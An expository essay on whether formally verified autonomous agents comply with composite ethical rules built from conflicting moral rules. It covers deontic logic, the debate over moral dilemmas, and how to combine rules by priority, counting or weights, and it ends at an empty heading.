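# Does a verified agent comply with an ethical rule built from several moral rules?

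## The question and the terms it needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program, or a machine it controls, has a stated property. It suits systems in which a fault can kill, such as aircraft controls and medical devices. Researchers in machine ethics, which studies how computing systems can reason about moral requirements or follow them, have asked whether formal verification can also show that an autonomous system behaves ethically. One obstacle is that people hold many moral rules, and some of these conflict in some situations.

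Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, illustrate the obstacle with an autonomous car. The car must never exceed 130 km/h on a highway, and a car without this property is simply defective. Suppose that a proof shows the car to have it. The car then goes into service among people who also care about two moral rules. One is a rule of caution, meant to protect life: on ice, at most 30 km/h. The other is a rule of respect for other drivers: on a highway, at least 80 km/h. With an arrow for "if … then", the three requirements are:

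- speed limit: lane = highway → speed ≤ 130
- caution: weather = ice → speed ≤ 30
- respect: lane = highway → speed ≥ 80

Mermet and Simon ask about an agent whose makers have already proved it correct, and whether its behaviour also satisfies an ethical rule in the world where it must work. That rule rests on several moral rules, which can conflict. On an icy highway, for example, caution and respect both apply, and no speed satisfies both. In a later French version of the work, *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017) name two uses for an answer. Developers could build agents that conform to a chosen ethic, and assessors could check agents whose developers never had ethics in mind.

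### Agents, runs and rules

An agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) model this mathematically in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*. The environment starts in some state, the agent picks an action based on everything that has happened so far, the environment moves to a new state, and the process repeats. A run is the resulting sequence of states and actions. In one run, the car might start on a dry country road at 60 km/h, turn on to a dry highway and accelerate to 110 km/h, and still be travelling at that speed on the highway after ice has formed. The car does not choose whether ice forms. In this model, the same action after the same history can lead to several different states, so one agent usually has many possible runs. An agent's behaviour is the set of all its possible runs.

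The specification formally states what the makers built the agent to do. A real car's specification would fill volumes, but here the speed limit stands in for all of it. Verification proves mathematically that every run of the modelled agent has a stated property. A behaviour entails a property when every run in it has that property. Verification therefore supports a much stronger claim than a good test record does. In *When Formal Systems Kill*, a primer on these methods for ethicists, Abramson and Pike (2011) compare software testing to putting a wing in a wind tunnel. Engineers try many inputs and hope that they cover the cases that matter, whereas a proof covers every possible input.

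Mermet and Simon define a moral rule as one that fixes which states are good or bad in a given context. Like the speed limit, the caution and respect rules each consist of a context followed by a condition. All three could serve as an invariant, a property that holds in every state the agent can reach. Caution and respect differ from the speed limit in status. A car that breaks the caution rule still works as a car, and the rule matters only where people expect the car to follow it. Even then, breaking the rule need not count against the agent. Mermet and Simon compare this to a person who steals out of hunger, whom few would call immoral although stealing breaks a moral rule.

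A further rule settles such cases by setting which moral rule takes priority in which circumstances. Mermet and Simon call this an ethical rule, though "composite ethical rule" is more explicit. For the car, one such rule is "Caution always comes before respect". Bonnet and colleagues give another, in which caution normally comes first but the order reverses when the car is heading to the emergency room. They assume that the ranking is total, meaning that one of any two moral rules has priority, and they take it as an input without addressing where it comes from.

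### Two methods of proof

In theorem proving, the verifier describes the agent by a logical formula and derives the property from it. For the speed limit, the derivation can go step by step along a run. The car starts out parked, so the limit holds at the beginning. The verifier then takes each possible action (accelerate, brake, change road) and proves that if the limit held before the action, it holds after it. For changing road, the proof fails unless the program makes the car slow down first, because a car doing 140 on some other road would break the limit by joining a highway. Once every case is proved, the limit holds in all states of all runs, however long they are. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe this as the ordinary way to prove a safety property, their term for a property that rules out "bad things". Software can check such proofs and find some of them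 unaided. Mermet and Simon work in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there is", where an automatic prover's failure may mean that the property is false or only that the prover did not find the proof.

Model checking replaces the derivation with a search. The verifier builds a model that defines all the agent's possible executions, and a program checks the property against each one. An execution that breaks the property is evidence of failure that an engineer can read and act on. But the number of states multiplies as the model grows. A model with 200 whole-number speeds, two kinds of road and two kinds of weather has 800 states. Adding a second car with its own speed and road multiplies that by 400, to 320,000, and a third car brings it to 128 million. Abramson and Pike report that techniques from the two decades before they wrote had made the search feasible for systems of well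 over 10²⁰ states, but they still count this growth as the limit on automatic proof. Mermet and Simon give it as their reason for preferring theorem proving.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, treat the two methods as ways to assess a formal specification against a formal description of the system. Every proof about the car is therefore a proof about a model of the car, under assumptions that Abramson and Pike divide into explicit ones (an input has at most a certain size) and implicit ones (nobody has smashed the computer). For an agent with sensors, it matters whether the property concerns the agent's beliefs or the world itself. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) argues for leaving the real world out of the model and proving only that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, where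 its beliefs are the information it holds about the world. A proof of this kind could establish that the car never chooses to exceed 30 km/h while it has ice on record. The proof would still hold if the ice sensor failed and the car drove at 100 km/h on ice, because the car would have no ice on record.

### From the specification to the rule

Let B be the car's behaviour, meaning the set of all its runs. Let S be the set of all runs that the specification allows, and E the set of all runs that comply with some ethical rule. Verifying the car against its specification establishes that B ⊆ S. Clarkson and Schneider define satisfaction this way, and *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) still uses their definition. Compliance with the ethical rule is a separate claim, B ⊆ E.

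If S entails E (S ⊆ E), the verified car complies with E because B ⊆ S ⊆ E. If S does not entail E, at least one run satisfies the specification but breaks the rule. The proof of B ⊆ S does not exclude that run from the car's behaviour, so compliance with E needs a separate proof.

The car produces such a run when it drives at 100 km/h on an icy highway, which is within the limit of 130 km/h but breaks the caution rule. A specification of at most 30 km/h on all roads in all weather would entail the caution rule, so the makers of a car that meets it could claim compliance with that rule without further work. But that car would break the respect rule on every highway it used.

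The car may comply with E even though S does not entail E. For example, its control software may slow it to 20 km/h on ice to maintain grip. B ⊆ E is then true, and someone could prove it from the program but not from the specification. This is why it makes sense to assess agents built without regard to ethics, which is Bonnet and colleagues' second use. Facts about the surroundings can also make a proof possible. If a car operates only where the temperature never falls to freezing, the speed limit and the climate together entail the caution rule, because the rule's context never arises. The proof holds as long as the car stays in that climate.

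Developers often prove a property of an early, loose design and then narrow the design in steps until it is executable code. A design that complies in this sense still complies after each step, because the step removes runs and adds none, so a design that lay within E stays within E. Clarkson and Schneider show that this does not hold for requirements that apply to a set of runs as a whole, which they call hyperproperties. Their example is a mean response time over all executions of a system, which no single run can break or satisfy. A design that meets such a requirement may no longer meet it after being narrowed. A moral rule on fairness could easily be of this type, for instance a rule that the car must give way to pedestrians as often in one district as in another. Caution and respect are simpler, because a single bad state in a single run is enough to break either.

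### Three claims about compliance

"The car complies" can mean that it satisfies every moral rule, that it satisfies the composite ethical rule, or that it does what the people who wrote the rule intended. The icy highway example shows the difference between the first two. The table compares different speeds in that example under two composite rules, one that always ranks caution first and one that always ranks respect first.

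| Speed on an icy highway | Speed limit | Caution | Respect | Caution first | Respect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | kept | kept | broken | kept | broken |
| 50 km/h | kept | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 100 km/h | kept | broken | kept | broken | kept |
| 140 km/h | broken | broken | kept | broken | kept |

No speed on an icy highway keeps both moral rules, so no car can be proven to satisfy them all there. But it is possible to prove that a car satisfies "caution first", and a car doing 25 km/h satisfies it while breaking the respect rule. The compromise of 50 km/h, which a human driver might choose, breaks both moral rules and fails under either ranking. The car doing 140 km/h satisfies "respect first" but violates its own specification, so complying with an ethical rule does not always entail meeting the specification either.

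An agent can comply with a rule as written without doing what the rule's writers intended. Mermet and Simon write the caution rule as a set of allowed speeds from 0 to 30, so a car that stops in the middle lane of an icy highway satisfies both caution and "caution first". People who adopt a rule to preserve life presumably do not want that. Dennis and Fisher place the question of whether a rule captures what people intended under validation, which asks whether the developers built the correct system, rather than verification, which asks whether they built the system correctly. They verified that a robot followed its ranking of preferences, but write that the proof left open whether the ranking matched the values of the people concerned.

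A car can satisfy every moral rule if it never enters a situation where the rules conflict. Suppose its route planner avoids highways whenever there is ice. On icy country roads the car keeps to 30, and the respect rule doesn't apply because the car isn't on a highway. On dry highways it does at least 80, and the caution rule doesn't apply because there is no ice. Every run satisfies both rules, so they don't need to be ranked. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, reports a more general point by the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who counts a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The caution and respect rules pass that test. Greenspan (1983), in a discussion of Marcus, adds the practical part of the view, which is that a moral code can still guide action if it contains a second-order principle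 that directs the agent to avoid conflicts.

"The car never enters a conflict" is a property of all runs, so a verifier has to prove it like any other. It is hard to guarantee because the agent controls only part of what happens. If the model lets ice form between one state and the next, a car that checks the forecast and joins a dry highway still has a run in which the highway freezes under it. Only a car that avoids highways altogether can guarantee that the conflict never arises. McConnell's objection to taking comfort in consistency applies to a car caught in such a conflict. In his example, a defence lawyer must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could always do both in a world without perjury, but that doesn't help her once her client has lied on the stand.

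## Why obligations can conflict: the argument in deontic logic

The lawyer whose client has lied on the stand seems to have two duties and no way to perform both. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can really be in that position. Some of the strongest arguments that this is impossible come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, date the academic discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright and say it began as a special case of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility.

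These arguments matter to a verifier because, in ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a verifier writes down an agent's moral rules in a logic that excludes conflicts, but the model contains a situation where those rules conflict. The description is then contradictory, so the verifier can prove both that the agent complies and that it does not.

### Standard deontic logic

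"O p" reads "it is obligatory that p", and "¬" means "not". So O ¬p means that p is forbidden, while ¬O p means only that p is not obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out the system known as standard deontic logic, which adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q)
- D: O p → ¬O ¬p
- necessitation: if logic alone proves p, it also proves O p

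Under K, someone who ought to visit Tom, and ought to hand Tom a letter if she visits him, ought to hand Tom the letter. D excludes the simplest kind of conflict, in which the same thing is both obligatory and forbidden. A book chapter also called *Deontic Logic* calls the name "standard" a misnomer because the system is no longer a standard. It also argues that the early systems were unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because they excluded conflicts. But the arguments about dilemmas still use the standard system's principles.

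The meaning of O comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A world v is acceptable from a world w if everything obligatory in w holds in v. O p is true in w when p holds in every world acceptable from w. The semantics also requires that each world has at least one world acceptable from it, which implies D. If O p is true in w, then p holds in at least one acceptable world, so ¬p is false there and is not obligatory in w.

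K and necessitation together yield two further principles, inheritance and agglomeration. By inheritance, if q follows logically from p, then O p implies O q. Necessitation turns the provable statement p → q into O(p → q), from which K gives O p → O q. By agglomeration, O p and O q together imply O(p and q). This follows by applying necessitation to the provable statement p → (q → (p and q)) and then using K twice. In terms of worlds, if p holds in every acceptable world and q does too, then "p and q" holds in every one.

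*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) gives an example of a conflict that these principles can be tried on. Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven this evening and another friend at the gym at the same time. She ought to keep each promise, but she can't keep both because the two places are far apart. Let p be "Mary is at the airport at seven" and q be "Mary is at the gym at seven".

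Standard deontic logic alone does not rule out Mary's situation. It contains no facts about distance, so "p and q" is not a contradiction in it, and Mary can be in two places at once in the acceptable worlds. D does not rule out her situation either, because neither promise is the negation of the other. A contradiction follows only if we add a principle connecting what Mary ought to do with what she can do.

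### From a conflict to a contradiction

Here ◇p means "p is physically possible" and □p means "p is physically necessary". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* derives a contradiction from a case like Mary's in two ways. The agglomeration argument uses the principle that "ought" implies "can" (O p → ◇p), which philosophers often attribute to Kant.

| Step | Formula | Reason |
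|---|---|---|
| 1 | O p | the promise to the first friend |
| 2 | O q | the promise to the second friend |
| 3 | ¬◇(p and q) | the distance |
| 4 | O(p and q) | 1, 2, agglomeration |
| 5 | O(p and q) → ◇(p and q) | "ought" implies "can" |
| 6 | ¬O(p and q) | 3, 5 |

Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other. The inheritance argument starts from the same three premises but does not require agglomeration or "ought implies can". It uses D and a stronger form of inheritance, called physical inheritance, under which anything that follows by physical necessity from something obligatory is also obligatory: □(p → q) → (O p → O q).

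| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | O p, O q, ¬◇(p and q) | as before |
| 4 | □(q → ¬p) | 3 |
| 5 | O q → O ¬p | 4, physical inheritance |
| 6 | O ¬p | 2, 5 |
| 7 | ¬O ¬p | 1, D |

Being at the gym means not being at the airport, so Mary's duty to be at the gym implies a duty not to be at the airport. By D, she can't also have a duty to be at the airport.

Most of the debate has concerned the agglomeration argument, perhaps because of an influential 1965 essay by Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas, this is odd, because the principles behind the inheritance argument are more plausibly true by virtue of their meaning. D follows from two modest principles, that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that whatever is permissible is not forbidden, so anyone who rejects D must reject at least one of them.

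Some formal systems have both links between "ought" and "can" built in. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently proposed defining obligation through necessity. In Kanger's version, d stands for "all normative demands are met", O p means □(d → p), and an axiom states ◇d. Both "ought implies can" and physical inheritance are then theorems. Anyone who adopts this system has assumed from the start that all demands can be met together, and Mary cannot meet all of hers.

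### Deontic explosion

Deleting D and keeping everything else makes room for conflicts, but a single conflict then makes everything obligatory. If O p and O ¬p both hold, O r follows for any statement r, such as "Mary breaks a window".

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O p | given |
| 2 | O ¬p | given |
| 3 | O(p or r) | 1, inheritance |
| 4 | O((p or r) and ¬p) | 2, 3, agglomeration |
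| 5 | O r | 4, inheritance |

Logicians call this deontic explosion. The possible-worlds picture gives the same result more quickly. No world makes both p and ¬p true, so a conflict leaves no acceptable worlds. Every statement then counts as obligatory, because it is trivially true in all acceptable worlds. Since r could equally be "Mary does not break a window", every action is both obligatory and forbidden. An agent could not use such a logic to choose an action, nor could a verifier use it to tell a good choice from a bad one. E. J. Lemmon, who believed in real dilemmas, wrote that a deontic logic without D contains only truisms and paradoxes.

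Anyone who accepts Mary's three premises therefore has to reject at least one principle from each of the two arguments, and also has to avoid explosion. There are four ways to reject exactly one principle from each.

| Principles rejected | Result |
|---|---|
| agglomeration and D | no contradiction, but Mary's duties no longer combine |
| agglomeration and physical inheritance | no contradiction, but duties neither combine nor pass to what they physically require |
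| "ought implies can" and physical inheritance | no contradiction, but Mary ought to be in two places at once |
| "ought implies can" and D | explosion |

The last combination fails because O ¬p still follows from Mary's duty to be at the gym by physical inheritance, and by agglomeration everything then becomes obligatory. Each of the others has a drawback, and whether it is acceptable depends on the reasons for giving up each principle.

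### Giving up agglomeration

Williams rejected agglomeration, as did Bas van Fraassen in 1973. Williams's reason, which Beirlaen quotes, is that a person who knows he is in a conflict thinks he ought to do each thing but does not think he ought to do both. "Can" works the same way. Mary can be at the airport and can be at the gym, but it doesn't follow that she can be at both at once. Williams thought moral reasoning looks more realistic without agglomeration, though he did not claim to have disproved it.

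The objection is that people need agglomeration when their duties don't conflict. Beirlaen takes an example from the logician John Horty. By law, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. He should obviously conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but he can't reach that conclusion without agglomeration, which combines the two duties into "fight or serve, and don't fight".

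Beirlaen proposes to allow agglomeration only for duties that a person can perform together. If Mary had promised to be at the gym at seven and at the airport at ten, she could conclude that she ought to do both. When both promises are for seven, she cannot draw that conclusion. Smith can combine his duties because he can both refuse to fight and perform alternative service.

This restriction is not enough if we keep ordinary inheritance. From her duty to be at the airport, Mary can infer that she ought to be at the airport or break a window. She can fulfill that duty while at the gym by breaking a window there, so the restricted rule lets her conclude that she ought to be at the gym and also either be at the airport or break a window. She can do this only by breaking a window at the gym, so something close to explosion has returned.

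Smith's reasoning and the explosion share their last two steps, but the "or" has a different source in each. The law imposed "fight or serve" on Smith, whereas Mary derived "airport or window" by weakening a duty she already had. Van der Torre and Tan (2003) use this difference by dividing the reasoning into two phases, so that duties combine only in the first and weaken only in the second. Smith combines his two original duties and then weakens the result to "perform alternative service". Mary's "airport or window" arises only in the second phase, too late to combine with another duty. The first phase must still not combine p with ¬p, because a contradictory duty could be weakened to any duty at all.

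If weakening always comes last, some reasonable conclusions can't be derived. Suppose someone has promised one friend that she will ring Ann and meet Jones, and another that she will pay Tom and avoid Jones. To conclude that she ought to ring Ann and pay Tom, she would have to drop the parts about Jones before combining the rest, which this order doesn't allow.

### Giving up inheritance or "ought implies can"

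A common response to the inheritance argument is to reject inheritance, and there are reasons to doubt it that don't involve dilemmas. In the Good Samaritan paradox, a passer-by ought to help a man whom thieves have robbed. Her helping a robbed man entails that he was robbed, so by inheritance the robbery was also obligatory. Inheritance also implies that a person who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. The letter example has the same form as the step in the explosion that introduces r.

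However, people rely on some kind of inheritance whenever they work out what a duty requires. If Mary ought to be at the airport at seven, and the only train that arrives in time leaves at six, she ought to be on the six o'clock train. A planner that could not draw such conclusions would be of little use. Some logicians have therefore weakened inheritance instead of dropping it, as Lou Goble does in a family of systems from 2005. Others keep the deontic principles and change the underlying logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. Their models include impossible worlds in which p and ¬p are both true.

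According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic, all these changes may be too drastic. Suppose the person who ought to visit Tom has also made conflicting promises about whether to meet Jones. Although that conflict has nothing to do with her duties to Tom, she can no longer conclude that she ought to hand over the letter, whether the logic drops agglomeration, weakens inheritance or tolerates contradictions. More recent systems, called adaptive logics, suspend a principle only for the obligations that conflict and keep it for the rest.

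Lemmon in 1962 and Roger Trigg in 1971 took real dilemmas to be counterexamples to "ought implies can". Rejecting the principle answers only the agglomeration argument. It also risks begging the question, because rejecting it only on the basis of dilemmas gives an opponent of dilemmas no reason to do the same. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong looked for independent reasons. Beirlaen reports one of his examples, the sentence "Jones ought to jump over the moon", which people can say without breaking any rule of language. If the sentence were true, "ought implies can" would imply that Jones can jump over the moon. But the example shows only that the sentence makes sense, and it counts against the principle only if Jones really has such a duty.

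A more serious case is a borrower who gambles away the money on the morning he must repay it. Most people would say he still ought to pay. A defender of "ought implies can" can answer that he ought to have kept the money, which he could have done, and that he now ought to start making amends, which he can do. This answer keeps moral rules useful as guidance, since nobody can follow an instruction to do the impossible.

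### Denying that dilemmas are real

Earl Conee in 1982 and Michael Zimmerman in 1996 kept the principles and denied that genuine dilemmas are possible. If the principles are true by virtue of their meaning, Mary's three premises cannot all be true. Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross had also assumed that a sound moral theory allows no genuine dilemmas. In this debate, a conflict is a genuine dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other. A person who breaks a lunch appointment to take a choking child to hospital faces a conflict but not a dilemma, because the duty to help the child overrides the duty to keep the appointment.

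Opponents of dilemmas reply to hard examples that a person's being unable to tell which of two duties prevails doesn't show that neither does. This reply is weaker when both duties come from the same rule, because a rule can't override itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and threatens to kill both if she refuses. Zimmerman answers that Sophie never had a duty, all things considered, to save each child, only a duty to save one or the other. In the notation above, O(p or q) replaces O p and O q, which removes premises that both arguments need. Few people think that a swimmer who can rescue only one of two drowning people does wrong whichever she rescues. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) makes a similar point about choosing among equally needy people when none of them has a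 particular claim on the person's help. But Mary's friends do have particular claims on her, because she made each of them a promise.

An argument on the other side, stated by Nair (2015) in *Moral dilemmas*, is that guilt is appropriate only for someone who ought to have acted differently, and that in some hard choices guilt is appropriate whatever the person does. Conee and McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, object that insisting the feeling must be guilt assumes what the argument is meant to show, that the person did wrong. Some bad feeling is clearly appropriate, but it could be regret, which does not require wrongdoing. An army medic who amputates a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic, to save his life, will regret the pain but has still done the right thing. Apologies don't settle the matter either because, as *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*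 points out, a person can owe one after doing the right thing.

*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes Thomas Nagel's different reason for believing in dilemmas. If values come from several sources that people cannot always compare, some conflicts between values may have no resolution. This argument does not depend on anyone's feelings, but it depends on a contested claim about value.

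Someone verifying an agent can leave much of this dispute open. Conee and Williams could agree that no agent in Mary's position can satisfy the rule "keep your promises" as written. They would disagree about what a proof of compliance with a composite ethical rule shows. If Conee is right, there is always some correct requirement, all things considered, and a composite rule is an attempt to state it, so an agent that satisfies a correct composite rule has done nothing wrong. If Williams is right, that agent may still have wronged someone.

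### Consistent rules that conflict

In 1980, Ruth Barcan Marcus held that real moral dilemmas exist and that they don't make a moral code inconsistent. In a case Greenspan discusses, a doctor has two patients in equal need and ought to save each, but can't save both. The doctor knows all the relevant facts, so the problem isn't uncertainty about which patient to save. There is also nothing wrong with the rule that doctors should save their patients.

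Marcus modelled her definition on the consistency of sentences, which are consistent if they could all be true together, even if some are in fact false. Similarly, rules are consistent if, in some possible world, people could obey all of them in all circumstances, even if the rules conflict in the actual world. The doctor's rule is consistent by this definition, because in some possible world no doctor ever has two urgent patients at once.

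Marcus's definition answers the objection that a code with dilemmas contradicts itself. O p and O q are not contradictory, even when nobody can do both. Even O p and O ¬p are not, since the contradictory of O p is ¬O p. But the two arguments above derive a contradiction from the obligations together with the facts and some general principles, so someone who accepts the definition still has to decide which principles to give up.

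Her test is also very easy to pass. Hamblin, in *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules*, describes a parking lot with two signs, one telling drivers to leave their keys in the dash and the other telling them to remove the ignition key. He calls this a quandary, a situation in which a person cannot act without breaking one of a set of rules. If the signs apply only to people who park, the rules count as consistent because drivers obey both in a world where nobody parks, even though anyone who does park breaks one of them. Payette (2017) distinguishes normative inconsistency from logical inconsistency, since a code can have the first without the second.

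Marcus's definition therefore guarantees only that an agent could satisfy every rule in some environment, not necessarily the one in which it will work. A care robot with one patient can satisfy the rule "go at once to any patient who calls", but the same robot with the same program cannot satisfy it on a ward where two patients call from opposite ends at the same moment. Waiting in the corridor would not help because, as Hamblin notes, doing nothing counts as doing something.

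### Conflicts from the rules and conflicts from the world

Williams set aside people whose principles could not all be satisfied in any possible world, such as a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting. He doubted that such cases raise interesting questions of their own. In the conflicts he cared about, the obligations are logically compatible, but circumstances make it impossible to satisfy both. He applied this account even to cases that look like contradictions. In Greek legend, a goddess holds back Agamemnon's fleet until he sacrifices his daughter, so it seems that he both ought and ought not to kill her. Williams redescribed Agamemnon's duties as furthering the expedition and refraining from the killing, which are compatible in any world where the goddess does not interfere.

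The difference determines what a designer could change in a machine, whereas for a person it is mostly a matter of diagnosis. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines it precisely. The paper starts from a moral problem, which consists of a set of values, an account of what each action does, and a starting state. The values are statements about whole histories, such as "nothing dangerous ever happens" or "the robot eventually reaches its destination", and they need not all be moral. A plan is a finite list of actions. Because every action has a definite effect, a plan and a starting state produce exactly one history. A moral problem is a moral conflict if no plan of any length produces a history in which all the values hold.

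Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. When a person blocks its way, it can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Suppose the robot's values are never to cause danger, never to annoy anyone, and to reach its destination without delay. If someone is blocking the corridor at the start, the robot must either ask or use the horn, so every plan fails at least one value. If the corridor is clear, the robot drives straight to its destination and satisfies all three.

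Grandi and colleagues define two stronger kinds of conflict. A physical conflict exists if the values and the account of actions produce a moral conflict from every possible starting state. A logical conflict exists if the values alone produce one, from every starting state and whatever the actions do. The blocked corridor is neither. The robot would face a physical conflict if it had to make at least one trip and never annoy anyone, but its wheels were so loud that every trip annoyed someone. This would not be a logical conflict, because quieter wheels would remove it.

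| Source of the conflict | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| starting state | someone is blocking the corridor | a clear corridor |
| what the agent's actions do | every trip is loud, and the robot must make a trip without annoying anyone | quieter wheels |
| the values themselves | the door must always stay shut and must at some point be open | different values |

The condition that values not be in logical conflict is similar to Marcus's condition for consistent rules, but weaker. It requires only that all the values hold together in at least one history, whereas Marcus requires a world in which no circumstance leads to a conflict.

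A program can check whether a robot faces a moral conflict by joining all the values into a single goal and looking for a plan that achieves it. If no plan exists, there is a conflict. This check is about as hard as classical planning. Grandi and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly, so a robot may be unable to detect a conflict in time.

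The definitions assume one agent in a known environment that changes only through the agent's own actions. If people can step into the corridor at any moment, the robot faces the same problem as the car on a dry highway that may freeze. Some plan satisfies every value in the history where nobody steps out, but no program satisfies every value in all its runs.

Duties held by different agents can also conflict. Suppose two robots each have a duty to deliver blood through the same narrow door by noon, but there is only time for one to get through. Either robot could meet its duty, but they cannot both do so. Whether this counts as a contradiction depends on how the logic treats O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas, some opponents of dilemmas hold that "ought" applies only to someone who can make a decision, and the two robots together are not a single decision-maker.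 On that view, their duties do not combine into a duty to do both, so the agglomeration argument does not apply, even though one delivery will still be late.

For an agent already in a conflict, Grandi and colleagues consider setting aside some of its values until it can satisfy the rest together. This alone gives no guidance, because any plan the agent picks can be justified by setting aside the values it violates. Setting aside as few values as possible does not always help either. If a robot must either kill a human or leave a door open, each option sacrifices exactly one value.

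## Ways of combining conflicting rules into one

A robot that must either kill a human or leave a door open needs a rule that counts killing as worse. Its designers could put the moral rules in a fixed order, or give each rule a weight and add up the weights. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, rejected the counterparts of both approaches in moral philosophy. He attributed to Kant the view that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, must never be broken to fulfil duties such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce good, so the way to resolve any apparent conflict is to find which action produces the most good.

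### Prima facie duties

Ross thinks neither theory matches what people believe on reflection. He thinks someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the appointment to prevent a serious accident, but the theory he attributes to Kant forbids this. If keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, with all other effects equal, Moore's theory requires breaking it. Ross thinks only a much greater difference in good could justify breaking the promise.

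Ross's alternative is the prima facie duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts this as the most innovative element of his theory. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a morally relevant feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper if it had no other morally relevant features. Ross means an objective fact about the act, although the Latin suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He compares it to a force such as gravity, which gives an object a tendency to move in one direction, while its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. In the same way, an act may tend to be right because it relieves distress and tend to be wrong because it breaks a promise. The right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

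Ross doesn't assign numerical weights to duties. He thinks that duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services have a good deal of force, and that the duty not to harm people binds more strictly than the duty to help them. Beyond that, he sees no general rules for comparing duties, and he quotes Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception". He answers the objection that this leaves people without a principle for hard cases by arguing that rival theories have the same problem. Anyone who tries to produce the most good must still compare goods such as knowledge and pleasure, and has only an opinion about which is greater.

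A verifier needs a written rule, because nobody can prove that a program follows an unwritten judgement. If Ross is right, any composite rule precise enough for a proof approximates what the agent ought to do, and it will probably be wrong in some cases its writers did not foresee.

### Strict priority, counting and weights

Consider a robot on a hospital ward with three moral rules:

- A: never leave an unsteady patient alone
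- B: deliver medicine on time
- C: go at once to any patient who calls

The robot is beside an unsteady patient when someone in another room, whose medicine is due, calls the robot. It can stay (option x), which satisfies only rule A, or go (option y), which satisfies B and C but not A. Suppose the makers have proved that the robot always chooses x in this situation. Whether it complies with a composite rule depends on how that rule combines A, B and C.

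Under strict priority, with A first, the robot compares its options on A alone. It considers B only if the options tie on A, and C only if they also tie on B. Option x does best on A, so the robot must stay, however many lower-ranked rules favour going.

If the composite rule requires breaking as few rules as possible, the robot must go, since x breaks two rules and y breaks one. But the count depends on how the rules are written, and the hospital can rewrite them without changing what it wants from the robot. If it merges B and C into a single rule about attending to other patients, each option breaks one rule and there is a tie. If it instead splits A into "stay within reach of an unsteady patient" and "keep an unsteady patient in view", each option breaks two rules and there is again a tie.

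Weights avoid some of this arbitrariness. Each rule gets a number for how bad it is to break, and the robot chooses the option whose broken rules have the lowest total. The robot must therefore stay when A weighs more than B and C together. For example, if A has weight 3 and B and C each have weight 1, going totals 3 and staying totals 2, so the robot must stay. If A has weight 2 instead, the options tie. If all three rules have weight 1, the result is the same as counting.

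Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce strict priority as long as an option breaks each rule at most once, because each weight is greater than the sum of those below it, but they stop doing so when the robot can break a rule repeatedly. If five calls go unanswered while the robot stays with the unsteady patient, the violations of C total 5, which is more than the 4 for breaking A. Raising A's weight only increases the number of unanswered calls needed to outweigh it, so if the number of calls has no limit, no fixed weights will reproduce strict priority. Designers therefore have to decide whether enough small violations can outweigh a large one. Ross thinks that a large enough gain can justify breaking a promise, so his view is closer to weights than to strict priority on this point.

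A rule can also combine strict priority with counting. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes an implementation of "prima facie duties" in which the designers rank ethical concerns, with killing worse than stealing and stealing worse than lying. To choose between two plans, the agent ignores concerns that both violate and compares the worst remaining violation in each. If these are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. The ward robot must therefore stay if A is ranked above B and C, but go if all three are ranked equally. The implementation takes its name from Ross, although he thought nobody could give a general ranking of duties.

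Breaking ties by counting violations can lead the agent to choose a plan whose second-worst violation is more serious. Suppose injuring a patient and injuring a visitor are equally serious, damaging equipment is less serious, and lateness and noise are less serious still. One plan injures a patient, is late and makes a noise. Another injures a visitor and damages equipment. Their worst violations are equally serious, so the agent prefers the second plan because it has two violations rather than three. If the agent instead compared the next-worst violations before counting, it would prefer the first plan, because damaging equipment is worse than lateness or noise. The rule "rank the concerns and break ties by counting" must therefore specify when the counting starts to be precise enough for a proof.

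### Maximal consistent sets

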